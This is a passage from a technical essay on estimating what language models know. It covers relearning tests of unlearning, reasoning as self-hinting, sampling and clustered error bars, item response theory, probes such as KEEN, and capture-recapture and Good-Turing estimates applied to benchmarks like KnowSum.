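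The test is valid only if the held-out facts cannot be inferred from the retrained ones. Suppose the retraining set says when a war ended, and the test asks for the year of the peace treaty. A model that had forgotten both could infer the treaty's year from what it had just learned, and the researcher would mistake this for old knowledge. Deeb and Roger therefore looked for facts with little in common, such as the years of various twentieth-century events. To check for such inference directly, they also made up people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, compared with 25% for guessing.

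In the main experiments, they applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}} .$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate does not correct for guessing, so it is somewhat too high. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the recovery rate would be 89%. Subtracting 25 points from each score to correct for guessing would lower the rate to 82%, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

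The result was different for the invented birth years, which the model had learned in a separate, later round of training. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy after retraining was also below 35%, close to that of the model that had never learned the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from a model's original training.

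They also checked that retraining can recover knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. Still, failing to recover the facts would not prove they were gone, because an unlearning method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some would not help uncover the others.

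Later studies show that a model can also score low after retraining because unlearning ruined its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some models regained little accuracy for this reason, while two versions of one method regained 27 and 30 points. A good score can also mislead if the test uses the same wording as the unlearning did. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), models tested on the original phrasings seemed never to have learned certain facts. On new paraphrases, those facts were 2.8 nats more predictable than they would be to a model that had never learned them, or about 17 times as probable.

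Researchers also disagree about what to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) favours measuring accuracy on held-out facts after retraining over measuring the gain in accuracy. Gains are hard to interpret when models start from different scores. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues that the model should be compared with one retrained without the facts, on internal states as well as answers.

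### Reasoning as a hint the model gives itself

A model that reasons before it answers generates its own hints. In Xia and colleagues' study, telling models to think step by step recovered 31.1 points more of the failed English words than a retry with the same number of samples, and 5.8 points more of the failed Chinese words. The instruction adds no information about the answer, so whatever helps must come from the model, though the model may have inferred the answer rather than recalled it.

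In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue that recall is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction might be where Oasis played their first gig, and a question in the other might be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

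By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps recall. They acknowledge that inference would produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

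The size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four 66% of the time, so the definitions alone would create a 33-point gap. In practice, results for the same fact tend to be correlated, which makes this effect smaller. Some gap also remains under a looser definition of known. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could answer questions asked in the same direction as the article for only 83% of the facts it had stored.

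The article's text, which averages about 116 words, is also a hint. Calderon and colleagues had a language model select facts that a reader could not guess from the text. Running the same test on articles written after the models were trained would be a stronger check, because any success there would have to come from the text or from inference.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Repeating the sentence helped more than writing it once, so the extra computation seems to matter even when the words mean nothing. But no amount of filler fully matched real reasoning when the model had up to 100 attempts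 at each question.

To test whether the content of the reasoning also matters, they extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and deleted any statement that linked the answer to the question. With reasoning switched off, the model did better when given this list than when given meaningless text of similar length. For example, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when given a list of the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler instead. The list may have prompted the model's memory, but it also ruled out the seventh king as an answer. As with the first-letter hints, this example therefore leaves open whether the hint revealed knowledge or supplied it.

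Hints that a model generates for itself can also mislead it. On the harder set of questions, the model answered correctly 41% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning text were true, and 26% of the time when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between reasoning texts for the same question.

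*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall. A model that fails to recall a fact with reasoning switched on may therefore still be able to recall it by reasoning differently.

### Checking a claim of knowledge against the training data

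A researcher with access to the training data can check whether a model had the chance to learn a fact. Ye and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text for the names of people, places and other entities. On four-option questions about the names that appeared most often, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 87% of the time. For names that appeared exactly once, it was right 54% of the time, well above its accuracy of 33% to 34% on events after its training.

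This lets us see whether a hint works differently on facts the model could have learned. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10 points for names that appeared once, but only 2 to 4 points for later events. We would expect this difference if the examples helped the model use knowledge it already had. The examples did not help the 32-billion-parameter model with either.

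The same comparison casts doubt on one of the paper's main results. Ye and colleagues report a probe score of 84% for names that appeared once, while the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 54%, and conclude that the model holds knowledge it cannot express. But the 84% is the average probability that the probe gave to correct answers, so it can't be compared with accuracy on four-option questions. Another probe, which chose among the four options, was right 76% of the time. However, that probe was also more accurate than the model, by 53% to 33%, on one set of questions about events after the model's training. Its advantage there cannot come from stored knowledge of the events, so some of its advantage on the rare names may not come from stored knowledge either.

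Searching the training text for exact names misses facts that the text expresses indirectly. The questions about later events are also harder than a random selection, because Ye and colleagues kept only those that the models had failed. The success rate on ordinary questions about unseen facts is probably higher.

### Controls for a test that uses hints

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question without the hint, with the same number of samples | How many answers would have come out on a further try |
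| Give a wrong hint of the same kind | Whether the content of the hint matters |
| Replace the hint with meaningless text of the same length | How much comes from extra computation |
| Hint at a wrong answer that fits the question equally well | How often a search alone could succeed |
| Give the same kind of hint for facts the model cannot have learned | How much the hint supplies by itself |
| Hide some facts in a model on purpose and try to recover them | Whether the test can detect knowledge that is there |

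The fifth control also provides a better value of $c$ for the guessing correction. If a model with hints gets 60% of the tested facts right, and 35% of comparable facts that it cannot have learned, it knows an estimated $(0.60-0.35)/0.65$, or 38%, of the tested facts. Setting $c$ to 25%, the chance rate on a four-option test, would have given 47%. The accuracy of the lower estimate depends on the two sets of facts being equally easy to guess from the hint.

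## Estimating average knowledge from a sample of questions

A test score measures a model's knowledge of only the facts tested. Researchers usually want to know about a much larger set, such as every fact in an encyclopedia's articles on chemists, but have time to ask only some of the questions. Sperling had this problem with his letters and solved it by choosing at random which row to ask about. Random sampling also works for language models, and it needs few assumptions when the goal is to estimate an average.

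### What a random choice of questions guarantees

Suppose the set has $N$ questions, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly when asked it alone, and 0 otherwise. The researcher wants the average $\mu$ of all the $x_i$, and draws $n$ questions at random, so that each has the same chance $n/N$ of being in the sample. The expected value of the sample average is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} x_i\Big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{n}{N}\,x_i = \mu .$$

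The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many such draws it would be right on average. This is true however the questions relate to one another, even if the model knows everything about half of the chemists and nothing about the rest, so that one answer about a chemist almost perfectly predicts the others about that chemist.

The calculation requires each $x_i$ to stay the same regardless of which other questions the researcher asks. Asking each question in a separate fork of the context ensures this, unlike asking them all in a single conversation.

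Sperling's average for a cued row was unbiased in the same way, regardless of how the tone affected the observer. When contexts are forked, the average also measures how much the model can derive from one fixed state.

The researcher also has to decide what to average over. Suppose a set covers 10 famous people with 50 questions each and 90 obscure people with 5 each, and a model gets 90% of the questions right for the famous people and 40% for the others. It then answers 66% of the questions correctly, but its average accuracy per person is 45%. The researcher can estimate the first figure by drawing questions at random, and the second by drawing a person at random and then one question about that person.

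Few benchmarks are random samples of any set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions. This assumption lets us calculate error bars, but they don't show whether the selection was biased. If a benchmark included only questions that earlier models had failed, for example, a low score with a narrow error bar would still be a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary questions.

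### How related questions widen the error bar

When a researcher draws $n$ questions independently and the model answers a share $p$ correctly, the standard error of $p$, its typical distance from the true average, is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

Often, though, researchers draw questions in groups. Suppose they draw $k$ entities at random and ask $m$ questions about each, so $n = km$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores for the same entity. Scores for different entities are uncorrelated because the researchers drew the entities independently. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances, and each entity adds $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$:

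$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2 + k\,m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the clustering correction. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of questions, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same precision. With ten questions about each of 100 entities, a correlation of 0.3 and an accuracy of 70%, the correction is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$. The 1,000 questions therefore give the same precision as about 270 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The table compares this design with others at the same correlation and accuracy.

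| Entities | Questions about each | Total questions | Effective questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 2.8 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 526 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

No matter how many questions the researcher asked about the same 100 entities, they would give no more information than $100/0.3$, or about 333, independent questions, so it is better to add entities.

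Miller's version of the correction allows groups of different sizes and estimates the correlations from the scores. Using Anthropic's models, he found that it made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages. The MGSM figure implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem, close to the 0.3 in the example. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error increased by only 10%.

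Related questions don't always need this correction. Anthropic recommends grouping scores by whatever the researchers drew at random, called the unit of randomization. If they drew passages, all the questions about one passage form a group. If they drew single questions from a list of millions, few of those drawn would concern the same entity, so the simple formula would be about right even if the list contained many related questions.

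Several answers to the same question also form a group. Repeating questions reduces the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. When a model answers in a single token, the researcher can remove all the error from random answers without repeating questions, by using the probability of the correct token as the score.

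These formulas also need a reasonably large sample. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, they give a standard error of zero, which is too small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova advise against using them for fewer than a few hundred questions, because they usually understate the uncertainty, and recommend Bayesian and other methods that work for small samples. For larger samples, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that uses decades-old methods to calculate clustered error bars from the results for each question.

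### Item response theory and local independence

A simple average treats every question alike, but a question that every model gets right does nothing to separate a strong model from a weak one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. In the version that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) use in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, a model of ability $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

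$$p_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models, and $c_i$ is the success rate of very weak models. With $a_i = 1$, $b_i = 0$ and $c_i = 0.25$, a model of ability 0 succeeds 62.5% of the time and a model of ability 2 about 91% of the time. Raising the difficulty to 2 lowers the weaker model's success rate to 34%.

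The theory estimates ability from many answers by multiplying their probabilities together. This requires local independence, the assumption that once a model's ability is fixed, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. The assumption can fail if one of two equally able models was trained on more text about Marie Curie, because that model will tend to do better on every question about her. The answers then contain less information than independent answers would, so the error bar is too narrow, as it is when researchers ignore groups of related questions.

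One can test local independence by subtracting each predicted probability from the actual result and checking whether the differences are correlated between questions. Li and colleagues did this for five benchmarks, each with results from more than 3,000 models. The average correlation was between 0.002 and 0.011, and at most about 2% of pairs exceeded a common warning level of 0.2. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well. Even so, if every pair of questions in an 89-question test had a correlation of 0.011, the clustering correction would be $1 + 88 \times 0.011$, or nearly 2, and the error bar would need to be about 40% wider.

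A habit such as favouring "Yes" can also link a model's results on questions about unrelated subjects. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models' results on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They added a term to the formula so that each model could do better on some questions than its overall ability predicts. Questions with the same correct answer often grouped together. In a task about following directions, questions whose answer was "Yes" formed one group and those whose answer was "No" formed another.

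On a task about humorous misspellings of names, two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers out of 250. One did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C. A small test with too many questions whose correct answer is A could easily rank these models in the wrong order. Across four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that errors were more strongly grouped when they scored the option letters than when they scored the option text. Scoring letters can therefore make errors less independent, even though it brought out more knowledge in the comparisons with probes.

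### Reducing a benchmark to a few questions

Running thousands of questions on every new model is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict the full score from a small subset. They start with complete results from many older models, choose questions that were informative about those models, and put only these to the new one. In the approach based on item response theory, the researchers estimate the new model's ability $\hat\theta$ from its answers and fill in the rest:

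$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{asked}} x_i + \sum_{i \notin \text{asked}} p_i(\hat\theta)\Big].$$

The second sum replaces random sampling with the assumption that questions that were hard for the old models are also hard for the new one. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods of this kind, including tinyBenchmarks and metabench.

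Li and colleagues' method, ATLAS, chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers and needs 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, its estimates of accuracy on the full benchmark were off by an average of 2.0 points with 41 questions, compared with 2.4 for 100 random ones. But on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, its estimates were off by 3.9 points with 70 questions, compared with 2.6 for 100 random ones.

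The accuracy of such methods on new models depends on how those models differ from the ones used for fitting. Li and colleagues fitted ATLAS to models released before May 2024 and tested it on 322 later models, using science questions. The average error rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. It rose by the same amount for Mixtral models when the fitting data included no Mixtral models.

The results are much worse for models stronger than any used for fitting. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 questions. When the old and new models came from the same range of ability, the best method was off by 2.7 points on average, compared with 4.8 for the plain average of a random sample. They then fitted the methods to the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The same method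 was off by 12.8 points, while the random sample's error was 4.6.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found the same pattern in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* with their own, better method, which chooses informative questions that do not duplicate one another. The table gives each method's typical error, in points, when it used a tenth of the questions.

| Method | New models similar to the old ones | New models stronger than the old ones |
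|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' best method | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks' main method | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Holding out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, barely changed the best method's error. The difficulty comes more from a model's greater capability than from its unfamiliar design, and new models are usually interesting because they are more capable than older ones.

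The method in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from statistics, predicts the new model's result $\hat{x}_i$ on every question and then uses the random sample to correct the predictions:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{x}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}(x_i - \hat{x}_i).$$

If every prediction is ten points too low, the second term adds them back. Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but even bad predictions do not bias it in large samples. In Zhang and colleagues' harder test, this was the only method that beat the plain average of a random sample.

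A subset of questions that predicts scores well may still be too imprecise to compare two models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that small subsets predict results on new questions almost as well as on the original ones, but can reliably rank two models only if the models differ considerably.

### Predicting accuracy from the state at a name

A probe can estimate how much a model knows about an entity without the model having to answer any questions. Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained such a probe, called KEEN, in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They took 3,472 entities and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each, such as where Napoleon was born. The label for each entity was the share of its questions that the model answered correctly. They then gave the model the words "This document describes" followed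 by the entity's name, and averaged the hidden states at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up. From this average, they trained a linear probe to predict the label. No entity appeared in both the training and test sets.

Across six models, KEEN's predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, compared with only 0.25 to 0.32 for the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Raw page views are a weak baseline, though, because a few pages have enormous numbers of visitors. On a related task, predicting how many claims in a generated biography were true, a rescaled version of page views reached 0.65 for Vicuna 13B, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. Gottesman and Geva report that KEEN did better in all the other cases. Their other baselines used different outputs of the same model, so the comparison doesn't show how much KEEN measures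 knowledge particular to that model rather than an entity's familiarity to language models in general.

These correlations support claims about groups, for example that a model knows more about high-scoring entities than about low-scoring ones, but they support much less about a single entity. Suppose accuracy varies between entities with a standard deviation of 30 points. With a correlation of 0.64, predicting accuracy from the KEEN score leaves an error with a standard deviation of $30\sqrt{1-0.64^2}$, or 23 points. A prediction of 55% for Napoleon would then be quite compatible with a true value of 35% or 75%. Gottesman and Geva also point out that the score does not show which facts about Napoleon the model lacks.

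Some of this uncertainty comes from the labels. If a model knows half of the facts about someone, its score on five random questions will typically be off by 22 points. KEEN may therefore track a model's knowledge of an entity better than the correlations suggest, but testing this would require more questions per entity.

KEEN scores can also differ systematically from a model's accuracy. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on paragraphs about one entity at a time. Its accuracy on other entities fell, but their KEEN scores hardly changed. They selected 85 entities for which accuracy had dropped from 50% to 24% without a drop in KEEN score. When they took the states at these names from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping most of the later layers, accuracy returned to within about one point of its original level. The states still contained the information,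 but the later layers were preventing the model from using it in its answers. A KEEN score is therefore better evidence of what information is available at the name than of what the model will answer after further training.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a simpler signal, whether a model recognises an entity at all. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent an internal state as a small number of active features out of thousands learned. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

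Across all four entity types, one feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first was active on "Michael Jordan" and the second on "Michael Joordan". The features that separated known from unknown entities most clearly were in the middle layers. The researchers had removed the intermediate cases, so the clean separation does not mean that these features can measure how much a model knows about an entity.

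The features affect what the model says. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent a fact about a player who does not exist. The interventions were large, about twice the size of the state itself, but the researchers also strengthened random features for comparison. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, but these had weaker effects on refusals.

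Recognising a name is also compatible with getting a particular fact wrong, as when a model places Obama's birth in Chicago.

### Combining a probe with a random sample

A score too imprecise for one entity can still improve an estimate of the average over thousands. A researcher could run KEEN on every entity in a large set, question the model about a random sample of them, and correct the predictions with the formula that Zhang and colleagues used for benchmarks. KEEN's training data would have to come from other entities. If further training had made the KEEN scores too high, the random sample would show this and the correction would remove the error.

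For Llama 2 7B, where KEEN's correlation with accuracy was 0.64, well-scaled predictions would cut the variance of the average by $0.64^2$, or 41%, as much as asking about 1.7 times as many entities would. Page views, with a correlation of 0.27, would cut it by 7%.

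## Estimating knowledge that no question has drawn out

A researcher needs a list to draw questions at random, and often there isn't one. For example, nobody can write down every theorem a model could name. The researcher then has only the items the model has already produced, and wants to know how many more it would produce if asked again. Most of the methods for estimating this come from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many animals they have not yet trapped.

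### Capture-recapture with two question formats

Suppose a researcher asks a model about a country in two formats, once for a list of facts and once for an encyclopedia article. The first format recovers 600 correct facts and the second 500, with 300 in common. So the first format had already found 60% of the facts in the second. If it found 60% of all the facts too, then 600 is 60% of the total, which must be 1,000. With $a$ and $b$ for the sizes of the two catches and $m$ for the overlap, the estimate is

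$$\hat N = \frac{a\,b}{m} = \frac{600 \times 500}{300} = 1{,}000 .$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, the simplest form of capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count tagged animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions other uses, such as estimating the number of faults in a large program. Here the two formats together yielded 800 different facts, so an estimated 200 remain unseen.

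The estimate assumes independent captures, where finding a fact in one format does not change its chance of appearing in the other. It also assumes equal chances of capture, where all facts are equally likely to appear within a given format. Facts in a language model clearly violate the second assumption, because a country's capital will appear in almost any format and its third-longest river in hardly any.

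Suppose the true total is still 1,000, half of the facts easy and half hard. The numbers are invented.

| | True number | First format | Second format | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts | 500 | 500 | 375 | 375 | 500 |
| Hard facts | 500 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 500 |
| All facts together | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 400 | 750 |

The two formats draw out as many facts as before, but the easy facts raise the overlap to 400, and the estimate falls to 750. The estimate is exactly right within each group, so the researcher could avoid the error by estimating easy and hard facts separately and adding the results. In practice, difficulty varies continuously, and nobody knows how difficult a fact is if no question has drawn it out.

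If fact $i$ has chance $p_i$ of appearing in the first format and $q_i$ in the second, the expected overlap is $N(\bar p\,\bar q + \text{cov}(p,q))$, where the bars denote averages. The covariance is positive when the same facts are easy in both formats, and the estimate of $N$ is then too low. The covariance is zero if either format gives every fact the same chance of appearing, but the obvious way to guarantee this is to draw from a complete list of facts, which the researcher does not have.

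Other failures push the estimate in either direction:

| What happens | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| The same facts are easy in both formats | Too low |
| The formats bring out different kinds of fact | Too high |
| Both requests are in one conversation, and the model repeats its earlier answers | Too low |
| Both requests are in one conversation, and the model avoids repeating itself | Too high |
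| The researcher counts two wordings of one fact as two facts | Too high |
| The researcher counts facts that the model invented | Usually too high |

Invented facts can greatly inflate the estimate. If each catch included another 100 invented facts, with none in common, the first estimate would rise from 1,000 to $700 \times 600 / 300$, or 1,400. Forked contexts prevent the two problems that come from a shared conversation. No formula can account for facts that cannot appear in either format, because the data contain no evidence of them.

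Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture against a known total. AI agents worked through queues of tasks while a separate program counted every action, and the estimate used three logs that each missed some actions. When Theodoro simulated random losses and matched records by an exact identifier, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Matching records by what the action did reduced this to 40% in one of two environments. In another test, actions that one log could not record became a fifth more likely to be missing from the other logs. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so someone looking only at the estimate would have had no reason to doubt it.

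The method did better in a live test with real losses. After Theodoro excluded 23 runs, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277. This was mostly because of a log of what the actions had changed by the end of the run. When Theodoro used only the other two logs, which relied on components that failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the same 277 runs. Two rewordings of one prompt may have the same weakness, because whatever keeps a model from mentioning a fact under one wording probably does so under the other.

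### What items seen only once reveal

A researcher can also ask the same question many times and count how often each item appears. Good published the basic idea in 1953, and according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) it came from his work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. If many items have appeared only once, others of similar rarity have probably not appeared at all. As Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain, the chance that the next draw is new is roughly

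$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of items seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of draws. If 1,000 draws include 50 items seen once, the next draw has about a 5% chance of being something new. This does not reveal how many new items there are. The 5% might consist of 100 items that each have a chance of 1 in 2,000, or of 50,000 items that each have a chance of one in a million.

Predicting the number of new items in a further sample takes more of the counts. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, tell how the naturalist Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Fisher's answer, which Good and Toulmin later improved, was

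$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75 .$$

To see where the alternating signs come from, suppose that a species turns up $\lambda$ times in two years on average, and that each capture is independent of the others. The chance of catching it exactly $s$ times is then $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^s/s!$. The chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is

$$e^{-\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda}\big) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

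The terms on the right are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice and three times in the first period. Adding these up over all species gives the expected number of new species, which is the number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on.

If the further sample is $t$ times as large as the first, each count $f_s$ has to be multiplied by $t^s$. For $t$ above 1 this soon becomes useless. To predict four more years of trapping, with $t = 2$, the six species that Corbet caught 15 times would contribute $2^{15} \times 6$, or nearly 200,000 species. Statisticians therefore use smoothed versions, which shrink the later terms:

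$$\hat U(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s f_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s\, P\Big(\text{Bin}\big(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\big) \ge s\Big).$$

The probability is that of at least $s$ successes in $k$ tries, each with a $1/(t+1)$ chance of success. It falls quickly as $s$ grows, and items seen more than $k$ times drop out of the sum.

### KnowSum's count of theorems

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply this estimator to language models in a method called KnowSum. It has five steps, which for mathematical theorems work as follows:

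1. Send the model the same prompt 30,000 times, each time asking for the names of 20 theorems. The prompt tells the model to aim for variety and to include rare theorems.
2. Discard any name that does not match an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki.
3. Merge different names for the same theorem, which means names that lead to the same page.
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
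5. Use the smoothed formula to estimate how many new theorems would appear in $t = 100$ times as many replies, and add them to those already seen.

The table gives results for six of the nine models. The last column, from the paper's appendix, shows how often each model gave its most frequent answer.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Appearances of the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
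| LLaMA-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 19,825 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 30,185 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 32,631 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 29,848 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 29,999 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 5,008 |

Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, as one would expect from the newer and stronger model. They conclude that estimating unseen knowledge can correct a misleading ranking.

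### Does the estimate measure knowledge?

Other parts of the ranking are much harder to believe. The estimated total of known theorems for a model with 3 billion parameters is over six times that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and over five times that for DeepSeek-V3, though both are far stronger models. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compared 38 models on their recall of scholarly references and found that recall improves with the number of parameters and with how often a topic appears in the training data. Theorems are a different subject, but it would be strange if the relationship were so strongly reversed for them. A direct check would be to ask the larger models to state the theorems that only the small model listed.

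Unequal numbers of replies explain some of the gap. The paper reports 30,000 requests for each model, but Claude's most frequent theorem appears only about 5,000 times. That theorem makes up 5.45% of Claude's valid answers, slightly more than one in twenty, so it must have been in nearly every valid list of 20. Claude's count therefore seems to come from about 5,000 replies. DeepSeek-V3's most frequent theorem appears 29,999 times, which suggests 30,000 replies, yet those replies contained only 148 different theorems.

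A better explanation for DeepSeek-V3's result is that it gives almost the same list every time. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, for instance, appears 29,982 times. The model also repeated itself on a task that required no knowledge. When Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job that a language model might dream of having, LLaMA-3-3B came up with 770 different jobs and DeepSeek-V3 with seven. In the theorem task, clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total, without changing what the model had learned.

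The matching step accepts some items that are not theorems. Mistral-7B's most frequent valid answers include "List of Theorems", which appeared 574 times and is presumably the title of a web page.

The 20 names in one reply are not independent draws, because a model avoids repeating itself within a list and one theorem about vector calculus tends to bring up another. But the replies are independent of one another, so the number of replies containing a given theorem still fits the formula's assumptions, whatever else those replies contain. The dependence within replies therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift it on average. The noise increases because a single unusual reply can add several rare theorems at once. Calculating the error bar requires treating each reply as one group, as with related questions in a sample.

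Noise is a serious problem here because KnowSum extrapolates so far. When Li and colleagues hid part of their data to check their estimates, the estimates closely matched the number of theorems in the hidden part, but that part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The published totals use $t = 100$, which means predicting what a sample 100 times as large as the observed one would contain. For 600,000 names, that is another 60 million. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that no method can reliably predict, for every possible distribution, beyond a $t$ proportional to the logarithm of the number of draws, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. At $t = 100$, their bound on the worst-case error is weaker than the guarantee from always guessing half the maximum.

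The weights in the formula make the totals fragile. For both Claude and LLaMA-3-70B, $k$ was 8. At $t = 100$, each theorem seen three times adds about 52 to the estimate, and each theorem seen four times subtracts about 65. If one theorem had turned up four times instead of three, the estimate would have fallen by about 118, which is more than the total of 81 unseen theorems estimated for Claude.

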